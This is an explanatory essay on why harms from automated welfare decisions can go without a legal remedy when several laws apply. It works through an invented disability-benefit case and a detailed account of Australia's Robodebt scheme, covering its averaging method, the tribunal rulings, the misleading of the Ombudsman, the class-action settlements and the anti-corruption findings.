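# Why harms from automated decisions can go without a remedy when several laws apply

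## How a harm can fall under several laws and still have no remedy

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or shapes so strongly that a human rarely changes it. Tax offices use such software to choose whom to audit, welfare agencies to grant or refuse benefits, and child protection services to decide which families to investigate. When one of these decisions goes wrong, several bodies of law usually apply. Each body of law, or regime, has its own rules about what counts as a wrong, who can bring a claim, which court or regulator handles it, and what sanctions are available. A court or regulator can order a remedy to repair a harm by stopping the practice, correcting the decision, awarding money or punishing the wrongdoer.

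Experience so far does not suggest that a person protected by six legal regimes is safer than a person protected by one. Serious failures have occurred even in places with no shortage of law. *The Automated State* (Engstrom, 2024) describes how a program called MiDAS wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people in Michigan for fraud and gave them a few days to respond. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused some 20,000 families of fraud, and in Australia the Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of unlawful debts.

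A harm is orphaned when at least two legal regimes partly cover it but no one is able or required to remedy it. An invented case shows how this happens.

### One refusal, six regimes

Ruth is 58 and has a chronic lung disease. She applies for a disability benefit in an imaginary country whose laws follow the common European pattern. The benefits agency processes claims with software it bought from a company, and the software treats a missed medical appointment as a sign that the applicant does not need the money. Ruth missed an appointment because she was in hospital. An official who clears forty files an hour sees the recommendation "refuse" and confirms it. The letter to Ruth gives "insufficient evidence" as the only reason. She falls behind with the rent and loses her flat. Eleven months later a newspaper publishes the rule about appointments.

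Six regimes touch this refusal.

- Administrative law, which governs how public bodies decide: the applicant may appeal, and a tribunal can cancel the refusal and have the agency decide again.
- Data protection law: anyone whose personal data an organisation uses may complain to an authority, which can order changes and impose fines, or may sue for compensation.
- Equality law: a person whom a rule disadvantages on a ground such as disability may sue, and a court can award money and forbid the rule.
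- Negligence: a person who suffers loss through the carelessness of someone who owed them a duty of care may sue for money.
- Criminal law: a public prosecutor may bring charges, and a court can fine or imprison the offender.
- The ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints about public bodies: anyone with a grievance against the agency may complain, and the ombudsman can recommend repair but cannot order it.

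Ruth wants her eleven months of unpaid benefit, compensation for the cost of losing the flat, and an end to the appointment rule. No single legal regime reliably offers her all three, even on paper. An appeal would recover the benefit, a negligence claim might cover the flat, and the equality court or the data protection authority would deal with the rule.

### The remedy chain

A regime can help Ruth only if all six conditions in the remedy chain are met. First, the victim, a journalist or a regulator must notice the harm and connect it to the decision. Without the newspaper, Ruth would have blamed the refusal on a poor application. Her position is common. *The Inscrutable Code?* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards, 2025) reports that British government has used at least 55 automated systems, and it quotes the researcher Joanna Redden's observation that people often learn of such a system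 only after it has failed them or become a public controversy.

The law must also count what happened as a wrong. Administrative law developed around officials who read a statute and weigh a case. Huggins (2021), writing on Australia, argues that this body of law fits automation poorly because code and law use different languages and logics, a decision may involve little or no human input, and the system may be opaque. Sometimes the harmful step has the wrong legal form. In the lecture *Australian Social Services Scandals*, Carney (2026), a law professor who sat for nearly forty years on the federal tribunal for welfare cases, describes a compliance system that gives unemployed people demerit points and suspends their payments. In one quarter it covered 641,135 people, gave demerits to 192,915 and suspended payments to 194,670. A tribunal cannot review the points or suspensions because they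 are not final decisions, although the points push people towards a lasting loss of income. European data protection law has a similar weakness because its special rule applies to decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards object that adding a token human can take a decision outside a rule of this kind, though the European Union's top court narrowed that loophole in the 2023 SCHUFA case.

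A remedy also requires someone with the right to bring a claim. The clearest example of a missing claimant is the US case *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Opponents of the death penalty challenged the refusal of the Food and Drug Administration, the federal medicines regulator, to act against prison officials who carried out lethal injections with drugs the agency had never approved for that use. The Supreme Court held that courts could not review the refusal, and later cases extended the principle to nearly all enforcement choices. Engstrom concludes that if someone challenged an algorithm that picks targets for enforcement, courts would now almost always reject the case without considering its merits.

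A remedy also requires someone whom a court can hold liable. An immunity, a rule that protects a state, an official or a company from lawsuits or prosecution, can remove the only sensible defendant. So can a long supply chain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with AI agents, which are programs that choose and take actions without a human approving each one. Technical standards can establish that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper calls this the "legal attribution gap". It promotes a registry that its writers designed, so they have a reason to present the gap as wide. But it also cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the airline's chatbot was responsible for its own statements. A court can hold a company liable under ordinary law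 where that company alone plainly runs the software.

The body that hears the claim must have the power to repair the harm, which an ombudsman lacks. The person must also bring the claim in time. Under Australian social security law, a person who queries a payment rate more than 13 weeks after the notice can have it changed only for future payments. Carney calls such a late victory purely symbolic.

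In Ruth's country the six regimes fare as follows.

| Regime | Noticed | A wrong in law | Someone may claim | Someone liable | Power to repair | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative law | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds | **breaks**: six-week limit on appeals |
| Data protection law | holds | **breaks**: the data were correct and an official confirmed the refusal | holds | holds | holds | holds |
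| Equality law | **breaks**: no one has figures on how the rule affects sick applicants | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Negligence | holds | holds | holds | **breaks**: the agency has immunity, and the company owed a duty only to the agency | holds | holds |
| Criminal law | holds | holds | **breaks**: only the prosecutor may bring charges, and declines | holds | holds | holds |
| Ombudsman | holds | holds | holds | holds | **breaks**: can only recommend | holds |

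Thirty of the thirty-six cells hold, and each link holds in five of the six regimes. Ruth still has no remedy, because all six links must hold in the same regime. She cannot use the ombudsman's generous deadline for her appeal, or the tribunal's powers for her complaint to the ombudsman. Let c(r, k) be 1 if link k holds in regime r and 0 if it breaks. Regime r gives a remedy only if the product of its six values is 1, and the harm is orphaned if that product is 0 for every r.

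The table is simplified in that each regime fails at only one point. In a real case, a prosecutor might also struggle to find an intentional offence, for instance. Even in the table, fixing one failure can be enough to provide a remedy for one harm but not for another caused by the same decision. If the tribunal could extend its deadline for good cause, as tribunals in many countries can, Ruth would recover her arrears. She would still have no remedy for the lost flat, because the tribunal cannot award money for it.

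### Safety net or regulatory commons

Six regimes failed Ruth, and a 2003 article by the American law professor William Buzbee gives a reason to doubt that a seventh would help. Buzbee described what he called the regulatory commons, after the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder on an open pasture gains the full value of an extra animal but bears only a fraction of the damage, so that together the herders ruin the grass. He applied this reasoning to the opportunity to regulate, which is neglected rather than overused. When a problem cuts across many jurisdictions and no law names a lead regulator, nobody is responsible for it. A regulator that steps in bears the whole burden of staff time, lawsuits and angry industries, while the others share the credit or undo the work. Voters cannot tell whom to blame for inaction, and every official can point to a colleague elsewhere. Urban sprawl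 was one of his examples, because local, state and federal bodies all influence it.

In 1969 the political scientist Martin Landau drew on engineering to defend overlap, arguing that reformers were wrong to treat every duplicate office as waste. An engineer who cannot make a part perfect installs a spare, and the system then fails only when both parts do. On this view, a second legal regime is a spare for the first. Human rights law worked in roughly this way when a court applied it to SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system, and brought the system to an end.

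Both arguments sound plausible, so I will compare them using invented numbers. Suppose that four independent regimes each miss 30% of harms. The probability that all four miss the same harm is 0.3 to the fourth power, or 0.0081. Out of 10,000 victims, a single regime would leave 3,000 without a remedy, and the four together would leave 81. Under these assumptions, Landau's argument is clearly stronger.

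Everything depends on the word "independent". Suppose now that half the victims never learn that software was involved, and that every regime waits for a victim to come forward. Let the 30% apply only to victims who know. Then 5,000 people are lost before any law comes into play, and the four regimes miss 0.8% of the others, or about 40. In general the share without a remedy is

u + (1 − u) × mⁿ

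where u is the share of victims who never learn, m is the miss rate of each regime and n is the number of regimes. However large n grows, the share cannot fall below u. So at least half of these victims go without a remedy, whether the country has four regimes or forty. A fifth regime would rescue 28 people. Telling one in five of the unaware victims about the software would rescue about 990. The floor disappears only if someone other than the victim can start the process, such as a regulator that inspects software on its own initiative.

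Buzbee worried about a different kind of dependence, in which regulators hold back because others might act. His argument was not mathematical, but a standard model, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann named the volunteer's dilemma in 1985, captures part of it. Each of n regulators wants somebody to deal with a problem and values that outcome at b. Acting costs c, which is less than b, so a sole regulator acts. When there are several, each does nothing with probability q. Acting yields b − c. Waiting yields b only if at least one of the others acts, so its average yield is b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹). In the balanced state, each regulator is indifferent between acting and waiting, so b − c = b × (1 − qⁿ⁻¹), which gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody acts is qⁿ, or (c/b) to the power n/(n − 1).

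If the cost of acting is 30% of the benefit, a sole regulator always acts. Two regulators both do nothing 9% of the time, four all do nothing 20% of the time, and the figure rises towards 30% as more regulators are added. Four regulators therefore leave 0.8% of harms without a remedy if they fail by accident, but 20% if they fail by waiting for one another.

The main question is whether a body may decline a case. A court generally has to decide a claim that a qualified person brings properly and on time, whatever other courts are doing, so civil claims and appeals work more like Landau's spare parts. Prosecutors choose their cases, and ombudsmen and data protection authorities also have some room to close a file, so Buzbee's theory fits them better. The definition of an orphaned harm therefore includes "must" as well as "can", because a victim gains little from a regulator that has the powers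 it needs but no duty to use them.

### Repair for one person and repair for everyone

Suppose Ruth had heard about the rule in time, appealed and won. The agency would pay her arrears, but the rule about missed appointments would stay in the software, and the next applicant to miss an appointment while in hospital would get the same letter. Ruth would have individual redress, which is repair for the one person who complains, but there would be no systemic correction, which means stopping or repairing the same error for everyone it affected.

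Most law works by individual redress. American public law, as Engstrom describes it, largely gives people a claim against the government after provable harm, and scholars have long known that such claims reverse single errors but do little to change the design that caused them. The Supreme Court has also said that litigants may not seek "wholesale improvement" of a government programme in court.

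When humans decided each case, an agency could learn about some of its mistakes from a small but steady number of appeals. Automation changes the ratio of appeals to decisions. Carney calculates that Robodebt increased the number of debts raised from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week at its peak, and that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. He gives several reasons: people had to go through an internal review first, tribunals could look only at finished decisions, and no one outside the agency knew which steps were automated. He considers such appeals a very weak check on errors at that scale.

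The opposite can also happen, as it did in Australia. From 2004 to 2020, the welfare agency Centrelink used an unlawful method to assign wages to payment periods when a pay fortnight straddled two of them. Some people received slightly too much and others too little. After a federal court confirmed the error, the government found that it could not work out the right amounts, because most payslips give a total for the fortnight and not the days on which the person earned it. Centrelink had the power to ask employers for the details but had chosen not to use it routinely. In 2025 Parliament passed an act that offered people up to $600 each, at a total cost of $286 million, and retrospectively validated the old method.

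A scheme like that reaches people who would never have appealed, and for small sums it may be better than thousands of hearings. But no one gets the amount they had been entitled to by law. In terms of the remedy chain, Parliament made modest payments and removed the wrong itself, so that a later claimant would have nothing to complain of. The government also declined to cancel all the resulting debts because it said this would be unfair to other debtors. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought that reason very weak, since the government alone had caused the overpayments.

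### Near relatives of the orphaned harm

Other failures look like this one to the victim, but each needs a different solution. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if Ruth had an excellent lawyer and unlimited money. If the lawyer finds no regime that treats her complaint as a wrong, no law covers the harm, and only a new law would help. Distress at being judged by a machine, with no error or discrimination, might be an example. If the lawyer wins at once, the law was sound but unenforced, and the solution is legal aid or more staff for the regulator. If the lawyer finds several promising regimes but loses under each for a different reason, the harm is orphaned.

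The test is hard to apply to harms that no one notices, because Ruth never calls the lawyer. In those cases, the question is whether the agency had a legal duty to tell her about the software. If it ignored such a duty, the problem is enforcement, but if it had no duty, the first link of the chain is missing.

Another related idea is the "problem of many hands", which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980 for cases where so many officials contribute to an outcome that no one of them seems responsible for it. In Ruth's case a programmer wrote the rule, a manager bought the product and an official clicked the button. Dividing the work this way can break the liability link, but a law can prevent that by making the agency liable as a body for all its staff. Even then, the claim can fail because it missed a deadline. A claim can also fail without many hands, as when one identifiable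 official makes every mistake but has immunity.

Terry Carney describes "algorithmic grey holes" as spaces for decisions "effectively beyond external review and accountability". The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus used "grey hole" in a 2006 book on emergency powers, for situations where legal safeguards exist but are so thin that the government can do almost as it pleases. Solow-Niederman's *Algorithmic Grey Holes* (2023) extended the term to algorithms. Georgia van Toorn and Carney then used it in an article on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's support through personal budgets.

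The scheme shows how a right of appeal can remain but lose most of its use. Under changes that the government planned to begin trialling in mid-2026, a standard assessment tool would help to set each person's budget. Participants could still go to the tribunal, but according to Carney it could in essence only run the scoring again. This would catch wrong answers entered by an official, but if the tool undervalues a condition, the second run would produce the same bad budget. In *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?*, van Toorn (2025) expected review and redress under the new system to be "vanishingly thin". The Human Technology Institute (HTI) in Sydney drew attention to a bill that would let the scheme's chief executive automate a broad range of administrative decisions, though it accepted that automation could bring benefits under the right conditions. Carney is less pessimistic than van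 Toorn about the appeals, and thinks that even weak review can do a good deal for fairness.

A grey hole of this kind exists within a single legal regime. There is a claimant, a defendant and a deadline, but no power to question the tool. The harm is left without a remedy only if the other regimes fail as well. For example, a disabled person given a bad budget might still have a claim under equality law.

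Engstrom separates practical gaps, such as the poor fit between individual appeals and mass errors, from deliberate ones, such as the American rule against reviewing enforcement choices. The courts' reasons for that rule were that agencies know more than judges about how to spend a small budget, and that no court can reconstruct why scattered investigators pursued one suspect and left another alone. The second reason is weaker when a single program ranks all the suspects, because a court can examine that program, but the first still holds. Engstrom also warns anyone who would close every gap that new rights to challenge the government slow it down, and that rich and well-organised parties tend to use them more readily than people in Ruth's position.

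## Robodebt in Australia, 2015 to 2026

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government, between July 2015 and November 2019, tried to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Department of Human Services and Centrelink ran the scheme. Its core method had no legal basis, and government lawyers had warned of this before the first letters went out. While the scheme ran, a tribunal, an ombudsman, a privacy regulator and a federal court each handled some part of it. The last compensation payments are currently projected to go out in July 2028.

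### How averaging created debts

In Australia the amount of a benefit depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight, and recipients with casual or part-time work report their earnings as they go. The tax office holds the total that an employer paid the person over the year. Robodebt's software divided that total by 26, treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight, and looked for fortnights in which the person had reported less.

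A student might earn A$1,400 in each of 13 fortnights, then stop work and live on benefits for the other 13. She correctly claims nothing while she works and correctly reports no income while on benefits. Her A$18,200 for the year averages A$700 a fortnight. In this example, with invented figures, a recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit and then loses 50 cents for each further dollar. An income of A$700 therefore reduces the benefit by half of A$550, or A$275. The software calculates that she was overpaid A$275 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits and owes A$3,575, although she owes nothing.

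The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", which would bring the student's bill to A$3,932.50. In *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, the federal judge Kyrou (2024) saw no justification for the fee in any circumstances. Averaging would not have created a false debt for a person on the same wage all year, because their average and actual income would have been the same. The false debts fell on people with irregular work, who make up a large part of the welfare population.

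Before Robodebt, according to Kyrou, an officer manually reviewed the files in which data matching had found the largest discrepancies, and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt dropped that step. It sent people an income figure that they had to disprove, and if they did not reply or their reply did not satisfy the department, the department raised a debt. The first round covered 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, according to the official overview reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2023). Many people therefore had to find payslips that were several years old.

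In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,070 each. The government collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, or roughly A$1,970 each, by cutting their later benefits, seizing their tax refunds and taking money from their bank accounts. Beach also noted many documented deaths connected to a debt.

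### The warning that Cabinet did not see

Human Services first raised the idea of calculating debts by averaging income in late 2014 with the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. The department's lawyers advised that the law was based on income actually earned or received in each fortnight, and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Policy staff added that a debt calculated this way might be wrong. A February 2015 minute to ministers recorded the Social Services view that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and asked the departments to work on the necessary changes.

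By 3 March the officials had a draft Cabinet proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor any legal risk and contained a false assurance that the method of assessing income would stay the same. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March, and the government never changed the law. In 2022 a new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with power to compel evidence. In a passage that Beach quotes, the Commission concluded that Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the legal warning had been dropped within weeks.

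Advice from an in-house lawyer is not binding, and the people who commission it largely control who reads it. The 2014 advice was sound, but it had no way of reaching anyone with a reason to act on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, considered the same question and advised that parts of the averaging method broke social security law. This advice had a very different effect. By then a test case was waiting for a hearing in the Federal Court, and in November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone.

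### Tribunal rulings that bound one case each

A person with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed the decisions of federal agencies. According to the evidence Kyrou summarises, the tribunal's first tier questioned averaging as proof of a debt in 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022. It accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case in about 114 others, so nearly four in five of these decisions went against the department's method.

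Carney, then still a member of the tribunal, made one of the early rulings in March 2017. Before ruling, Carney ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of the questions unanswered. Carney held that averaging could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. The department's lawyers found no grounds to challenge the decision.

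The remedy process worked at every step for that applicant, but nothing changed for anyone else because a first-tier ruling settled only one debt. The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the decisions. The second tier usually published its rulings, so the department could keep its losses unpublished by not appealing, and it never appealed against an adverse first-tier decision. In May 2018 an internal recommendation advised against an appeal because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

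Australian rules oblige the government to behave as a model litigant, and Kyrou considers that the department should have drawn Carney's ruling to the tribunal's attention in later cases, but it did not. The Royal Commission found that no one had told the head of the department about the adverse rulings. According to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the inquiry that she had never read the key 2017 decision.

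The department defended itself by citing disagreements within the tribunal, which were real, as the 114 contrary rulings show. But those disagreements were a reason to seek an authoritative answer, and the department was free to choose whether to seek one. The 431 rulings were about one for every thousand people with an unlawful debt. A new tribunal has since replaced the old one and must publish rulings with wide legal significance.

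### Two watchdogs

By the end of 2016 journalists and welfare groups were publicly criticising the scheme, and in January 2017 the department paused it for repairs. The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. In principle this was the ideal check, because it did not require any victim to understand the software.

The Ombudsman depended on the departments for information. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on its later inquiry into six individuals, gives the Royal Commission's account of what followed. At a meeting on 16 January 2017, Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman later received that advice, along with an incorrect 2017 advice that a lawyer had written under pressure and a false explanation that Human Services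 had since changed its plan in a way that met the original objection. The department held back the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the plan had not changed.

In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the legislation, and the scheme started up again. Ruth's ombudsman failed her because it could only make recommendations, but the Australian Ombudsman did not even recommend stopping the scheme. Its favourable finding was more useful to the department than no investigation would have been. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, also responded to critics by using information about individual welfare recipients in the media. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power that discouraged open discussion of the scheme's faults.

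The Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, had also started to look at the scheme by August 2017, according to iTnews headlines. That October, the government refused to halt the programme, citing a lack of evidence. OAIC's *Securing personal information* (2020), an assessment by the Commissioner's office, examined whether the tax office took reasonable steps to secure the income data in its data-matching programs. Staff did the fieldwork in March and April 2019 and published the result in July 2020, months after the government had given up the method.

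Even a prompt assessment of this kind would have missed the fault. The student's yearly total of A$18,200 is accurate, and the tax office can keep it perfectly secure. The error is in what Human Services inferred from that total, which a test of data security does not examine.

### Cancelled debts and the first test cases

A court could settle the legal question for everyone if a case reached judgment. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse in Melbourne, brought the first test case over a debt of about A$4,000. The department cancelled the debt and then argued that the case had no "utility" because nothing was left to decide. A press report from the time, reposted on the blog theworker1891 (2019), describes this and adds that Victoria Legal Aid, a public legal service, then brought a second case for another client, Deanna Amato.

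Amato's debt was A$2,754, and the government had already seized her tax refund of about A$1,700 to put towards it. Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019) reported that in September 2019 the department recalculated the debt and told the court that the true overpayment was A$1.48. This time the government did not argue that the case had become pointless, so the case continued. On 25 November the government conceded that it had acted unlawfully in raising the debt by averaging, adding the 10% fee and taking the refund. It paid Amato A$92 in interest, and the court made orders by consent without a full hearing. Masterton's case was resolved afterwards.

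Cancelling the debt therefore stalled one test case but not the other because of a choice the defendant made. Cancelling a A$4,000 debt gives one person full individual redress and costs the government about 1/440,000 of the total it was claiming. A government that can do this each time a good case appears may never face a ruling on its method. This is harder to do against a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of a large group. Lawyers for Robodebt victims filed one on 19 November 2019.

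### What refunds and negligence could repair

The class action made two claims. The first was unjust enrichment, an old civil claim for the return of money the defendant had no right to keep. The second was negligence, for economic loss and for the stress, anxiety and stigma of being pursued for a false debt. Before the court considered a settlement, the government had withdrawn the A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The refunds met most of the first claim, leaving mainly the cost to people of having gone without their money.

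The negligence claim covered much more of the harm, but it was weak. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, and it is doubtful that a department owes one when it administers a statute. Australian law also rarely compensates distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness. Barristers at Level 27 Chambers noted that the court regarded the negligence claims as "something of a distraction".

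In June 2021 Justice Murphy approved a settlement of A$112 million in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021). Spread over all 381,000 people who had paid, it would have come to less than A$300 each before legal costs. Almost one-third of the class action group received no payment (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021, *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient*). The court also declared that a debt decision was invalid where the government had relied only on averaged tax data and had no other evidence of steady earnings. This gave the whole group a general ruling, which 431 separate tribunal decisions had not produced, but it came about nineteen months after the government had stopped using the method.

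### Misfeasance in public office

One civil wrong fits deliberate abuse by officials better than negligence does. Misfeasance in public office has four elements, which Beach sets out and describes as not easily made out:

1. An act is invalid because it goes beyond the power that the law gives.
2. A public officer does the act while purporting to carry out public duties.
3. The officer knows that the act is unlawful or is recklessly indifferent to whether it is, and also intends harm, knows that harm is likely, or is consciously indifferent to the risk.
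4. The act causes damage to the claimant.

By 2021 the government had in substance conceded the first element, and the second and fourth looked manageable, so the third was the obstacle. Murphy accepted that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but considered proving that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful a different matter. Little of the material before the court was strong enough to prove that. The judge recalled the saying that between a stuff-up and a conspiracy one should usually choose the stuff-up.

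The defendant in the class action had the evidence. Justin Warren, a technology expert, had asked for the scheme's founding documents in 2017 under freedom of information law. The tribunal that eventually heard the dispute allowed the release of only one of the twelve documents at issue, according to the Grata Fund, an organisation that reported on the case. The class action also required each side to hand over relevant documents, but many of the important ones did not emerge that way either.

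The Royal Commission made many thousands of documents public, including papers that the victims' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class action, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement, more than three years after the court approved it in 2021. They argued that no judge who had seen the new evidence could have found A$112 million a reasonable settlement of the claims. Their proposed misfeasance case concerned five senior officials, four at Human Services and one at Social Services.

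No court decided whether the appeal was too late or whether the officials had committed the wrong. The two sides reached an agreement through mediation in July 2025, and in June 2026 Beach, with their consent, set aside the 2021 orders, allowed the new claim and approved the new settlement. Beach commented that the officials' states of mind would have been contested at trial, but that making the government liable for its employees would have been "smooth sailing". Beach added that the case was even stronger for the period from 2017, when the problems were well known.

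The claim also needed a funder. Omni Bridgeway, a company that finances lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds, had put in about A$5.9 million by May 2026. Beach accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case, and that without one the victims might have received nothing more. The company asked for 15% of the compensation, or A$71.25 million, and Beach allowed A$35 million. It appealed in August (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). Hundreds of thousands of people had a formal right to claim, but in practice that right depended on whether an investor found the risk attractive.

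### Whom the 2026 settlement pays

The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the money from 2021. Of this, A$475 million is compensation, A$13.5 million covers legal costs and up to A$60 million pays for running the scheme. Most members of the group can choose between a fixed sum and an individual assessment.

| Category | What happened | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debt based wholly or partly on averaging; the government collected none of it | A$1,000, with proof of some loss |
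| 2 | Debt based wholly on averaging; the government collected some or all of it | A$1,750, no proof needed |
| 3(a) | Averaged debt, later recalculated; the government had collected more than the new amount | A$1,750, no proof needed |
| 3(b) | Averaged debt, later recalculated; the government had collected no more than the new amount | A$1,000, with proof of some loss |
| 4 | Robodebt letter, then a debt based on income details that the person supplied | None, and no assessment |
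| 5 | Someone close to a group member whose death a Robodebt materially contributed to, and who became mentally ill as a result | None; individual assessment only |

People can receive more through an individual assessment, including up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm resulting from a financial or physical loss, and up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Without Category 5, which is new, the settlement would have excluded bereaved relatives. Two mothers whose sons had died spoke at the hearing.

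People in category 4 receive nothing because the government never raised an unlawful debt against them. Five objectors complained about this, one of them arguing that these people had suffered despite doing nothing wrong. Beach understood the point but found the exclusion fair. People in category 4 received the same letters and had to search for payslips just as people with unlawful debts did, but the law does not treat that burden as a wrong when the resulting figure is correct. Even an excellent lawyer would probably not have helped them, so their complaint is closer to a harm that no law covers than to an orphaned one.

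A much larger number will go without because they did not register. In 2021 people did not have to register, and the money went to eligible members whose bank details the government already had. This time people had to register, and only about 34.4% of the group had done so when the court considered the settlement. One objector warned that many victims were vulnerable and would not realise they had to act. Beach did not treat the rate as a sign of approval or discontent, but accepted that people who struggle to deal with officials might not have registered. The court admitted late applicants, and about 125,000 people had registered by the time of the approval, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Any leftover compensation money goes back to the government.

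The benefits system could also have taken back part of what the court awarded. Compensation normally counts as income for welfare recipients and can trigger rules that recover earlier payments. Parliament passed the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill on 17 September 2026 to prevent this. According to the summary on OPAX, a parliamentary tracking site (*Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), the new law keeps the payments out of social security and veterans' income tests and out of the recovery rules, including those of the disability insurance scheme. Ministers have also promised to exempt the payments from income tax, but the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* gives only a plan to legislate before the end of the 2026–27 financial year.

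SBS reported that the Royal Commission had advised against a compensation scheme because it thought one would be too complex to set up, and had urged higher welfare payments for everyone instead. There is a case for that advice, since administering the 2026 settlement may cost A$60 million. But higher payments would not have helped victims who had since found steady work.

### Findings of corruption without a prosecution

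The Royal Commission placed its findings about individuals in a sealed chapter and on 6 July 2023 referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption. The resulting investigation, Operation Myrtleford, began only in April 2025. Its report of March 2026 found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

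The commission did not refer either Withnell or Wilson to the federal prosecutor. It judged that the admissible evidence could not prove the alleged offences beyond reasonable doubt, because the law bars key admissions and statements made in its investigation from criminal proceedings. Inquiries of this type can make witnesses answer questions even when the answers incriminate them, because witnesses would otherwise often stay silent about official wrongdoing. In return, the law stops prosecutors from using those answers against the witness at trial, so that the state cannot force people to convict themselves.

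The two bodies also apply different standards of proof. The commission makes findings on the balance of probabilities, though it requires stronger evidence for more serious allegations, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Results can differ even under the lower standard. The sealed chapter contained a finding against another official over the misleading of the Ombudsman, and its wording covered conduct that was either intended to mislead or merely had that effect. The anti-corruption commission did not find that official corrupt.

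The inquiries did not necessarily prevent a conviction. A suspect in an ordinary police interview can refuse to answer, so without the inquiries the admissions might never have been made. Prosecutors can still use emails and other documents, but the commission judged that these were not enough without the admissions. In the civil case, the documents that the public inquiry published gave the claimants the proof of knowledge they had lacked, and they used it to reach a settlement.

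### Official dishonesty or a gap in the law

One reading of these events is that the officials were at fault, not the law. Averaging was unlawful from the start, as lawyers said in 2014, and most tribunal members who examined it agreed. According to a summary released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the Royal Commissioner wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to keep the scheme's lack of legal foundation hidden. Officials also broke existing duties, such as the model litigant rules. On this view, new legal powers would be wasted because officials who deceive an ombudsman would also deceive any body that replaced it.

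The argument is convincing for two of the checks. If officials had told Cabinet about the legal problem, the scheme might never have begun in that form. If Wilson had been candid with the Ombudsman, the scheme would have been hard to restart in April 2017, and most of the later harm would not have occurred. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point.

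The other failures could have happened without anyone lying. An honest department that preferred the 114 favourable rulings could have gone on applying averaging to everyone who did not appeal. An assessment of data security would have missed the error whoever supplied the files. Cancelling a test claimant's debt is lawful and can look generous. Hundreds of thousands of letters went out over four years, but the anti-corruption commission, with compulsory powers and more than 40 witnesses, found corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated. Indifference is much more common than conspiracy, and the Royal Commissioner was also struck by how little interest anyone took in whether the scheme was legal.

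The compensation is the strongest evidence of a gap. In 2021, when the case looked like a blunder, the victims got their money back and shared A$112 million in compensation. After evidence emerged that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million. The comparison is rough, because a change of government and the parties' bargaining positions also affected the second sum. But the new claim that justified it was misfeasance, which requires a guilty mind. The larger payment therefore depended on what officials knew, although a false debt does a person the same harm whether the official behind it was lying or mistaken.

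Robodebt's averaging and Centrelink's older method of splitting wages between payment periods were both unlawful ways of assigning wages to fortnights. The 2025 act on the older method expressly does not validate Robodebt's averaging (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025). Robodebt victims who repaid a false debt can now claim A$1,750 or more, while people affected by the older method have only the modest payments that the act provides.

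## The Dutch childcare benefits affair

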